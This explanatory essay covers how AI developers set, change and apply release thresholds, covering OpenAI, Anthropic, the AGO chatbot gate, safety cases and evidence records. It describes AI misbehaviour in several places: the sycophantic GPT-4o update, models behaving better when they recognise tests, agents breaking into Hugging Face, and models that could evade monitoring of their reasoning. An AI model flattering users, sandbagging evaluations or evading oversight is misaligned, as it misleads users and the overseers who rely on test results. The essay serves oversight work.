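Even a threshold that stays the same can cause trouble if nobody can measure it. Under the policy in force in early 2026, Anthropic had a threshold for a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. A model that crossed it would need ASL-3 security and a written argument that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic could conclude that it was below the threshold. Once models can do such tasks, Anthropic can no longer use this test to show that they are below the threshold and has to rely on judgement.

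Anthropic had to rely on such judgement when it decided on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Its policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic partly did this by publishing a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 the same day. It had promised such a report for every clearly more capable successor when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5. The public therefore got much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required, although the determination itself was hard to check.

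Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new research threshold involved AI compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April, Anthropic specified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. It called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance. But researchers' productivity is only one contributor to progress, so a model could double it without reaching the clarified threshold. The threshold therefore became harder to reach for anyone who had read the February text as referring to productivity.

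*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a filing to investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, on the basis of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's expected research and the second concerns a single model. A threshold for the company's overall progress can block a particular release candidate only if the rule also specifies which candidates it affects.

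Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, explaining briefly on its policy page that the change was "to better track the threat model of concern". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were already in use by 12 June. Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the policy showing the old and new wording, and its August Risk Report has a section on the change. To tell whether the change affected the June launch, an outsider would also need to know whether the same test results crossed the threshold under each definition.

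### OpenAI's reading of its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about what a rule means. This was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. For that level, OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the next column, which describes the risks, mentions models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

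The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of launching the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the group was also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

OpenAI denied this. It wrote in the system card that it had recently realised the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy. It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

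The framework's wording favours the critics, though not decisively. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary written before the dispute, says the High level "probably" requires these safeguards for large-scale internal use. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI links a report on misalignment safeguards to long-range autonomy, which supports its account of what it meant.

OpenAI's evidence about the model is harder to accept. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, yet in the same system card it described results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" and reported that the US government's testers had seen the model keep making progress on difficult security tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High ability in cybersecurity because it could not rule this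 out, but that the model lacked long-range autonomy because nobody had demonstrated it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, the disputed condition would have made no difference.

How the rule was interpreted mattered a great deal, because OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use was not yet adequate for a report on the risks of internal deployment. The monitoring checked the model's actions after the fact and could not stop harm as it happened. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch. This is the critics' best point, since it holds whichever interpretation is right.

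The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the Midas Project's founder, who asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. The incident involved later models, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability. But it came only five months after OpenAI decided it did not yet need the safeguards.

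### A threshold with no standard behind it

A threshold is of limited use if nobody has decided what should happen when a model crosses it. In April 2025 OpenAI defined the Critical level of capability but did not specify which safeguards would be sufficient for it, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

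On 18 August 2026, eleven days after its first warning about Astra, OpenAI announced that it would revise its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and launched Astra in September under the existing framework, before the revision was finished.

OpenAI tightened its practice during those weeks. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. It also extended its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

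These steps were costly, and nothing suggests that OpenAI weakened a rule to release Astra. But it worked out what counted as sufficient while a valuable model was awaiting release. Without an earlier standard, outsiders can't tell whether Astra met a demanding requirement or OpenAI set one it knew Astra could meet.

### When the threshold itself is wrong

Many evaluators would object that people who fix a threshold early do so when they know least, so they may choose a test that measures the wrong thing or a limit that is far too strict. Anthropic made a similar argument in October 2024, when it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and instead required a reasoned case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It said that predefined tests may miss new risks or be more cautious than the danger warrants, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve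 them beforehand. It also stopped treating an early level of autonomous ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought that level dangerous enough.

OpenAI's tests of Astra show why a test sometimes has to change. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers during training, a problem known as contamination. It built a second version of the test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. An evaluator who insisted on the original test would have learned less. OpenAI published the old score and explained why it had added the new test, so readers can judge the change.

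The objection is right that tests must change, often between one model and the next and sometimes in the middle of an evaluation. That does not justify letting people who want a launch loosen the standard for a model whose results they have seen. Replacing fixed tests with a reasoned case makes such loosening easier, because the writers of the case can decide afterwards which evidence counts. A company can keep some flexibility by fixing the tests separately for each candidate shortly before testing begins, without asking the board to approve them each time.

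The difficult case is a limit that proves too strict for a model that would do a lot of good. If M could help hospitals find security flaws, each month of delay would leave them exposed for longer. The approver can then release M as a declared exception, rather than rewrite the rule so that M passes. An exception keeps the failed result on record and makes a named person answerable for the choice.

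### Change control

In engineering, "change control" is a set procedure for changing something that other people rely on. For a threshold, the procedure can start with a short written proposal containing the old text, the new text, the reason and the evidence. The proposal should also state which candidates are under test and whether its writer has seen their results. The people deciding need to know this, although a good reason is still good if the writer has seen the results.

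The decision to change a threshold should go to someone other than the person who approves releases, such as a risk committee of the board or, in a small firm, an outside adviser. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, while OpenAI's leadership decides on both launches and changes to its framework. An approver who controls both can change a failed test instead of overruling it.

If the rule changes while a candidate is being tested, the evaluators should work out the verdict under both the old and new rules and include both in the release record. For M, the record would list a fail under the upper bound, a pass under the plain average, and the date of the change. This takes almost no extra work, since both verdicts use the same test results.

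A company can apply a stricter rule at once, but it should apply a looser rule only to models whose testing has not yet begun. This is reasonable because a company has a strong motive to loosen a rule that blocks a launch and seldom has a similar motive to tighten one. Under this procedure, Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the older security standard or be released as an acknowledged exception.

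A company could get around the procedure by making a trivial change to M and calling the result a later candidate, so a looser rule should not apply to a version that differs from a failed one only in small repairs. Even a new model often resembles the last one, and people who know how M performed can guess how its successor will do. That is another reason to have somebody else approve the change to the rule.

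A company should treat a clarification as a change if the new wording could alter the verdict on any candidate. Anthropic described its April 2026 rewording as a clarification, and OpenAI described its reading of the misalignment rule in much the same way. Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic left unintended ambiguities to the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, and aimed to clear them up in the next update. It is safer to apply the stricter reading to the current candidate. Courts often do something similar when they read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it.

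### Weaker safeguards after a rival's release

OpenAI planned in advance that it could lower its safeguards after a rival's careless release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause allowing this is narrower than Fortune's description, because the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's.

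The argument for such a clause is reasonable. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, strict filters on OpenAI's model mainly inconvenience honest users. A company that expects this pressure also does better to set its conditions beforehand than to make them up in the week a competitor launches. Anthropic had a similar provision in 2025 with a looser trigger, which let it consider lowering its safeguards if a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold soon without equivalent protections, though it also committed to pressing the US government for regulation.

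The conditions are weaker than they look, because OpenAI only has to show that its safeguards are better than the rival's, by any margin. If other companies have similar clauses, one careless developer can lower the standard for everyone, since the others only need safeguards slightly better than that developer's.

It is also hard to judge whether a second dangerous model adds meaningful risk. The rival may later repair its filters or withdraw its model, and criminals would then use OpenAI's weaker version. The clause sets no number for a "meaningful" increase and does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves its own.

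Rival models can influence OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. In ordinary reviews of whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group consider the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework does not require OpenAI to give public notice when this happens, so a rival's careless launch could affect the decision without anyone outside the company knowing.

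When OpenAI announced Astra, it defended the launch by citing its own safeguards. It did not use the clause that lets it loosen its rules if a rival releases a model without proper safeguards. If it ever does, it could treat the change like any other loosening, with board approval and a record of the verdicts under both the original and the looser rule. The change should end as soon as the rival withdraws its model or properly protects it, because the reason for it will be gone.

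## Turning test results into a decision

A rule fixed in advance determines whether a model meets the standard, but someone still has to decide what to do next. The fictional model M gave five harmful answers to 400 prompts, which put the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers at about 2.6%, above the 2% limit. The approver could refuse M or ask for a larger test, since the first was too small to show much either way. The better choice depends partly on things the score doesn't reflect, such as who would use M and what the evaluators noticed that no test measured.

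### The approval meeting

The approver should receive the evidence in writing a few days before the meeting. It includes a description of the exact model proposed for release and its intended users, the standard that applied when testing began, the evaluators' full report, an assessment of the safeguards and the residual risk, and any objections from staff. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also asks for the Safeguards Report to state any notable limitations of the information in it. Other companies could copy this, because an approver cannot tell from a score that the testers ran out of time.

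At the meeting, the head of evaluation should speak before the head of product, so that the discussion starts from the evidence rather than the launch date. The approver checks that the evaluators tested the version up for release, compares each result with its threshold, hears the objections and gives one of four answers.

| Answer | When it fits | What it could mean for M |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The candidate meets every requirement, and the approver accepts the residual risk | M goes to the users named in the proposal |
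| Approve with conditions | The evidence supports a narrower or better-protected release | If the 2% limit covers only public access, vetted hospital security teams get M |
| Ask for more evidence | The results don't settle whether the candidate meets the standard | The evaluators run a new test with 1,200 fresh prompts |
| Refuse | The candidate clearly fails, or the approver won't accept the risk | M stays unreleased until engineers change it and evaluators test the new version |

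Conditions for release should be specific enough for someone to check, such as "staff review every flagged session within 24 hours" rather than "monitor closely". OpenAI's release of Astra was in effect a conditional approval, since the company decided that the model's cybersecurity ability required stronger safeguards.

An approver who can only say yes or no may approve a doubtful result when a launch date is near. *RAGWarrant* (2026), a proposed procedure for approving new versions of company chatbots, therefore separates three kinds of negative answer. "Inconclusive" means that the range of uncertainty crosses the threshold, the evidence is mixed or the sample is too small. "Reject" means that the evidence favours keeping the current version. "Block" means that nobody can safely evaluate the candidate, for example because the origin of the evidence is unknown. A rejected model needs more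 engineering, but M's result is inconclusive, so M needs testing on more prompts.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a simpler scheme. It promotes a version that meets every target, holds a near miss for engineers to examine, and rejects a version if any score falls too far short, for example below 70% of its target. The scheme doesn't account for how much evidence supports each score, so a test with ten questions and one with ten thousand can lead to the same decision.

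Like any retest, a new test gives the candidate another chance to pass by luck. The approver should therefore specify the test before anyone runs it and limit the number of further attempts. With a second test of 1,200 prompts, a model exactly at the 2% limit would have about a 7% chance of passing at least one of the two tests.

A model should stay unreleased while it is unclear whether it has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 for this reason.

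### Recording reasons and dissent

The approver should write down the decision, the reasons for it, any conditions and the residual risk they accept. They should also state what would change their mind, which makes it easier to notice later that the decision needs review.

OpenAI's framework has no rule for recording disagreement within its Safety Advisory Group. Because the chair makes the group's final decision, the chief executive could receive a recommendation without learning that half the members opposed it. Similarly, NASA's top officials did not know that engineers had opposed the Challenger launch.

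A company can prevent this by having each adviser write down a view before the discussion and having the approver then answer every remaining objection in a sentence or two. Staff may write more cautiously if they expect a court to read their objections. But an objection raised only aloud is easy to forget or deny, so a cautious written objection is still better than an unwritten one.

### How AGO AI Quality Gate decides

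Ordinary companies face a smaller version of this decision whenever they update a chatbot. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes AGO, a system that an IT consulting firm uses to advise clients on such updates. The chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up passages in a company's documents and bases its answer on them. The stakes are much lower than in a frontier release, but AGO has unusually exact rules for incomplete evidence.

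AGO checks each test answer in three ways. Fixed rules check for the right sources and forbidden phrases. Other rules check for leaked personal data, passwords and attempts to hijack the chatbot. A second language model scores whether the retrieved passages are relevant, whether the answer sticks to them, and whether it addresses the question. AGO then gives each test question one of four outcomes and combines these into an outcome for the whole test.

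| Outcome | For one question | For the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The answer fails a critical check, such as the one for personal data | At least one question gets "block" |
| Not evaluable | There are no results | No question has any results |
| Manual review | The answer fails a less serious check | No question gets "block", but at least one needs review or has no results |
| Promote | The answer passes every check that counts | Every question gets "promote" |

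AGO therefore never counts missing evidence as a pass. If the judge returns a garbled score, AGO marks that check as failed and sends the question to a person. Zeloni and colleagues explain that recording a zero would make the error look like a terrible answer, and that changing an impossible score to the nearest valid one could turn the error into a confident pass.

AGO also compares the candidate with the current version. If *p*_A is the current version's true pass rate and *p*_B is the candidate's, the regression risk is

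ρ = P(*p*_B < *p*_A − δ | data)

ρ is the probability, given the test results, that the candidate is worse by more than δ, the smallest drop that matters in practice. The default δ is 0.03, or three percentage points. AGO blocks the candidate if ρ is at least 0.8, sends it to a person if ρ is between 0.5 and 0.8, and promotes it if ρ is below 0.5. A low ρ never overrides a "block" from the other checks.

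To calculate ρ, AGO starts by treating every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *k* passes in *n* questions, its estimate of the pass rate becomes the distribution Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*). It does this for each question category and combines the categories by weight. It then repeatedly draws a random pass rate for each version, and ρ is the share of draws in which the candidate's pass rate is more than three percentage points below the current version's. If the current version passed 90 of 100 questions in a single category and the candidate passed 85, ρ would be about 0.66, so a person would review the candidate.

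### How often a worse version gets through

Zeloni and colleagues tested this comparison on simulated data, because their clients' data is confidential. Some candidates had true pass rates five points lower than the current version's, and others had the same rate. They compared AGO with a naive gate that promotes any candidate whose measured pass rate is no more than three points below the current version's. The figures for AGO in this table come from a stricter setting, which sends a candidate to a person once ρ reaches 0.40 instead of 0.50.

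| Test questions | Worse versions that the naive gate promotes | Worse versions that AGO promotes | Unchanged versions that AGO holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 48.6% |
| 30 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 47.3% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 39.3% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 30.0% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 23.8% |

The stricter setting promotes 22–35% of the worse versions, compared with 29–42% for the naive gate. With the default cut-off of 0.50, AGO promotes 30–44%, no better than the naive gate, because ρ reaches 0.50 roughly when the best estimate of the drop is three points, which is also where the naive gate stops promoting. The more elaborate calculation helps only if the company sets a stricter cut-off, which means reviewing more harmless updates.

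Most of the remaining error comes from the tests being small. With 200 questions, luck typically moves the measured difference between two versions by about 3.6 points, so a real drop of five points often looks like less than three. A rough calculation with the same pass rates suggests that AGO's stricter setting would need about 1,300 questions to promote only 5% of versions with a drop that size. Asking both versions the same questions and comparing their answers pair by pair could also reduce the noise. Zeloni and colleagues plan to study this.

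At these error rates, if one candidate in ten were five points worse and the rest unchanged, only about 3% of the versions AGO promoted after a 200-question test would be worse, not a quarter. A company could probably accept that for a chatbot that answers questions about holiday leave, but not for a filter that blocks help with biological weapons.

The simulation also covers only the statistical comparison. Under AGO's rule for the whole test, a single failed question sends a candidate to a person. At the simulated pass rates, even an unchanged version would have only about a 5% chance of passing 20 questions without a failure. In practice, much therefore depends on how well people review the candidates, which the simulation did not test.

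Any gate that compares each version only with the one before it can also miss a slow decline. Ten updates that each lower the pass rate by two points would all stay within AGO's margin, but together they would lower it by twenty points. A company should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed standard.

### Checking the AI judges

A gate that relies on an AI judge can be no better than the judge. Before a judge's scores count in a new subject area, AGO's users must compare them with the verdicts of two people who work independently. They need at least 30 examples for a rough check and 100 for real decisions, with a fair share of both good and bad answers and some borderline ones. Until the judge does well enough in this comparison, its scores can send a candidate to a person for review but cannot block it. If the provider changes the judge model, the users must repeat the check.

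Zeloni and colleagues tested two OpenAI models as judges of whether answers stuck to their source documents, using 1,200 answers from a public benchmark. They measured the chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. The cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored 0.60, and GPT-4o scored 0.78. GPT-4o's results ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on a set of expert questions.

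The cheap judge never returned a malformed score and gave plausible explanations, so without the comparison nobody would have noticed how weak it was. The benchmark's own labels also contain some errors, because they came from language models that its creators had calibrated against people. Newer judges are probably better than these two, but a frontier developer that uses an AI grader still needs to measure the grader's errors. If M's grader found five harmful answers but missed half of the total, there were about ten.

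### What a safety case adds

Scores alone do not show why a release is safe. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, which is M's limit, an attacker has about an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 35 attempts. Whether that is acceptable depends on how useful one answer is to the attacker and how quickly the developer bans people who keep trying.

The developer has to explain such connections in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper divides a safety case into four parts.

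| Part | What it contains | Sketch for M |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What "safe enough" means | M does not meaningfully increase the chance of a major attack on hospitals |
| Argument | Why the system meets the objective | Attackers seldom get a harmful answer, and the developer bans most of them before they get several |
| Evidence | The support for each step of the argument | A 1,200-prompt test, and a trial of the system for banning attackers |
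| Scope | The conditions under which the argument holds | Access only through verified accounts, with all filters on |

The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and the approver uses it to decide. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. The safety case must show that the company followed its own policy and also justify the thresholds in that policy. It also shows the approver what the argument depends on. For example, if the trial of M's banning system went badly, the argument would fail even if every test score stayed the same.

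OpenAI's Safeguards Reports come fairly close to this. The framework lists claims such a report could include and suggests ways to test each one. Examples are that attackers cannot get the model to use its dangerous ability, that monitoring catches them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

Specialists in older industries are more critical of how AI researchers have used safety cases. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and engineers usually develop one from the start of a design until the system is retired. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most work on safety cases for frontier AI concentrates on the moment of deployment and on tests that found nothing dangerous. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, rather than because test flights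 end without a crash. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document serves only to approve a decision that has already been made.

Ziosi and colleagues argue that a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, and that it is less useful when risks are numerous or hard to model, as they are in frontier AI. In such cases, it may create a false sense of safety. There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective.

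These criticisms are good reasons not to treat a safety case as proof. It can still help an approver find the weakest step in the argument for a release, especially if the reviewer tries hard to refute that argument. Some researchers would also have a second team write a "risk case" for the opposite conclusion. Feakins and colleagues note that the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Anthropic gets some of the same benefit when employees criticise its draft Risk Reports and the approvers read their comments.

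### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch. The automated test results generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small group and compares the results with those of the old version. But some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI researchers were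 working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but none of the company's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update because the users in the trial had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged the trial by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on such a test whether or not its answers were good for people. The expert testers' unease was more independent evidence, even though they could not quantify it.

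By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, but the harm to people who had acted on the model's encouragement was harder to reverse.

OpenAI then changed its approval rules. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block a launch based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even if an A/B test looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned early trials with volunteers for some updates, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

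These rules could explain why OpenAI cited deception when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, although the company does not track deception under its Preparedness Framework. Since May 2025, deception has been on the company's list of problems that can block a launch.

A company can't refuse every model that makes one tester uneasy, but it can ask the tester for examples, have a colleague look for the same problem independently, and delay the launch by a few days if both find it. In OpenAI's case, a short investigation might have turned "slightly off" into a specific problem that the company could measure.

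### When a model recognises a test

A good result is also weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would with real users. This was part of the reason Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The system card reports that Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in early tests, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that it thought it was being tested. Apollo therefore did not think these tests could reveal much about the model's alignment.

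The error can be large. Suppose M gives harmful answers to 1% of the prompts it recognises as tests and 5% of the others. If it recognises 90% of the evaluators' prompts, they will measure a rate of about 1.4%, while real users will see a rate close to 5%. A larger test would only measure the 1.4% more precisely.

OpenAI's framework uses the term "sandbagging" for a model that responds to tests very differently from how it performs in real conditions. Evaluators must then find a method that overcomes the problem, or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. M's evaluators could count only the prompts that M did not recognise as tests. The 400-prompt test would have about 40 of these, and even if none drew a harmful answer, the upper bound on M's rate of harmful answers would be about 7%. Getting that bound below 2% would take at least 149 such prompts with no harmful answers.

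This method works only if the model's written reasoning shows when it has recognised a test. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a higher level of risk at which a model can evade monitoring of its reasoning. Such a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and evaluators would wrongly count the prompt as unrecognised.

If a model can tell that it is being tested, this mainly weakens good results as evidence. If M gives dangerous help even when it suspects a test, the approver can usually treat the failure as real. If M passes but often recognised the test, the approver could ask for more realistic prompts, perhaps based on how the company's own staff use the model. A limited release to vetted users would provide better evidence because their requests are real, but the approver would have to be willing to expose those users to a model whose behaviour outside tests is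 still uncertain.

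## What the evidence bundle contains

Suppose the fictional model M goes to its first users, and three weeks later one of them gets it to write a working attack on a hospital's network. The company needs to know whether the evaluators had tried that kind of attack, whether they had tested the filters running that day, and who had known about the weakness. By then people's memories will differ, and some staff may have left.

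The company can answer these questions if it kept an evidence bundle, the complete set of documents, data and approvals that one release decision was based on. The bundle's index, called a manifest, is a machine-readable list of every component with its version and digital fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file.

### The fields of the bundle

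No single standard covers the whole bundle. The fields below are a workable minimum for a frontier release, though the law may require more and may set how long a company must keep the records.

| Field | What goes in it | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The fingerprint of every weight file | Did users get the model that the evaluators tested? |
| Surrounding system | Versions of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), filters, tools and any substitute model | Did a change outside the model cause the problem? |
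| Tests | Test sets, code, settings and raw logs | Can someone else repeat or regrade the test? |
| Threshold document | The text in force when testing began | Did anyone move the limit afterwards? |
| Results | Counts, rates and uncertainty for every attempt, including failures | How strong was the evidence? |
| Departures from the plan | Each change, the reason, and whether the person making it had seen results | Did the evaluators run the test they had planned? |
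| Open findings | Each unsolved problem, with an owner and a due date | Did the company know about the weakness? |
| Safeguards | Each protection, the test of it, and the residual risk | Which protection should have stopped this? |
| Approvals and dissent | Names, dates, reasons, objections and the replies to them | Who accepted the risk, and who disagreed? |
| Waivers | The requirement the model missed and the limits of the permission | Which rule did the company knowingly set aside? |
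| Expiry | The date or event that ends the approval | Was the approval still valid? |
| Monitoring and rollback | The signals that staff watch, who may act on them, and how to withdraw the model | How soon could the company have noticed and stopped it? |

The fingerprint of the weights identifies only part of what users get. New standing instructions can change a model's behaviour without changing the weights, as OpenAI's overnight repair of GPT-4o showed. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes a design for controlling releases in which one fingerprint covers the model, its prompt, its tools and the rules that route requests.

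The test files matter because people often find mistakes in a test after it has ended. AGO, the system for approving chatbot updates, keeps a fingerprinted copy of the test set and settings from every run, so someone with the right version of the code can reproduce the decision. In checks before their main experiment, Zeloni and colleagues found that a bug had silently limited how many documents reached the AI judge, and that examples from different datasets shared an identifier. An average score would probably not reveal either fault. The bundle should also record the exact version of any AI grader, because providers can change the models they host without notice.

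Fingerprints also help when a problem affects several releases. If M's engineers discover that a test set leaked into the training data, they can search old manifests for its fingerprint and find every approval that relied on it.

#### Recording what is missing

A single rate can hide large gaps in the evidence, as Eslamimehr's own experiment shows. He sent 84 prompts to each of ten models and had AI graders score how much harmful help the responses gave, from 0 to 1. Eight of the models averaged between 0 and 0.033. The models returned 794 responses, but the graders produced valid grades for only 375. Two models had no graded responses about chemical or biological risks.

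Eslamimehr reported these gaps and did not give the two models an overall score. But his paper's archive leaves out the individual responses and grades, so readers can't use it to regrade the answers or check how the gaps affected the result.

AGO's evidence labels would make such gaps easier to see. Its users mark each piece of evidence as observed, declared, inferred or missing, and explain how anything missing affects the decision. For M, "only verified users can log in" is declared evidence until somebody tests it by trying to log in without verification. The approver can then distinguish safeguards that have been tested from those that someone has only declared.

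#### Keeping dangerous records private

Raw logs are the hardest part of the bundle to share, because they may contain working attacks or personal data. A company can keep them in a restricted store and put only their fingerprints in the manifest. An investigator who later gets access can confirm that the files are the originals. Eslamimehr's public index works this way, listing a fingerprint and a risk category for each prompt but no harmful text.

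An outsider could identify a short text, such as a prompt, by guessing it, calculating the guess's fingerprint and checking for a match. Adding a secret random string to each text before calculating its fingerprint prevents this.

### A sample record for model M

This is the front page of M's bundle. It assumes that the 2% limit applies to every release outside the company, so M needs a waiver. A real record would give the full fingerprints, and people's names as well as their roles.

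```
RELEASE RECORD M-014 (fictional)

Decision       Approved with conditions, 20 March 2026
Users          At most 1,000 vetted hospital security staff
Expires        19 April 2026, or when any component changes

Weights        7c1e...09fa
System prompt  Version 12, b83d...4e71
Filters        Version 5.2, 19a6...d2c0
Tools          Code sandbox version 3; no web access

Threshold      Release standard 4, in force 2 February 2026:
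               95% upper bound on harmful answers below 2%
Test           400 unseen attack prompts, 11-13 March 2026
Test files     Prompts 55d0...a3b8; code and settings e917...6c24;
               raw logs 02bf...71de
Result         5 harmful answers (1.25%); upper bound 2.6%; FAIL
Other attempts None
Departures     Testing began two days late; method unchanged

Open finding   Filters untested in languages other than English
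               Owner: head of product. Due: 3 April 2026
Safeguards     Refusal training, filters, verified accounts
Residual risk  A persistent user may get some harmful answers
Waiver         W-3: the 2% limit, for these users only,
               until 19 April 2026

Dissent        Head of evaluation: test 1,200 prompts first.
Reply          Approver: hospitals need the tool now. The larger
               test will finish before any wider release.

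Monitoring     Staff review flagged sessions within 24 hours
Rollback       Incident lead closes all access; a rehearsal on
               17 March took 14 minutes

Signatures     Head of evaluation (results)
               Head of security (weights and access)
               Approver (decision, waiver and residual risk)
```

Anyone with this page can recalculate the upper bound and see that M failed. If the record contained only the 1.25% rate and the word "approved", a later reader would probably think M had passed.

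The approval covers at most 1,000 users, through 19 April. The reply to the dissent can also be checked by seeing whether the 1,200-prompt test finished before any wider release.

The head of evaluation signs the results separately from the approver's decision. If the approver later changes "FAIL" to "PASS" in the results, the evaluator's signature no longer matches the text.

### When users get a different version

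Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 shows how much two versions of a model can differ. Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score put it in second place. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters.

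LMArena measures user preference, not safety, and Meta had disclosed, though not prominently, that the tested and released versions differed. The same mistake would be far more serious in a test for harmful answers, because the approver would rely on results for a model that users never received. A record with the fingerprints of both versions would have shown that they differed, but only a new test could show how much the difference mattered.

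Most mismatches probably have more ordinary causes. Engineers may compress a model's weights after testing to make it cheaper to run, or fix a bug in a filter. Either change alters a fingerprint even if it has no effect on safety. The bundle should then record which tested version the new one came from, and the evaluators should repeat enough of the tests to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

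#### Packages published from a failed test run

In May 2026, attackers targeted TanStack, a project that makes open-source tools for building websites, and published software from a release process that later failed its own tests. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes the attack. SLSA is a set of security levels for building and distributing software. The attack involved ordinary software packages rather than a model, but the same weakness could affect an AI developer.

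The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured automatic check ran their code with the project's privileges, which let them plant malicious files in a store of reusable components. When TanStack's release process later loaded those files, the files copied a login token from the server's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious packages. The release run then failed its tests, but the packages were already public. The attack went on to affect more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral.

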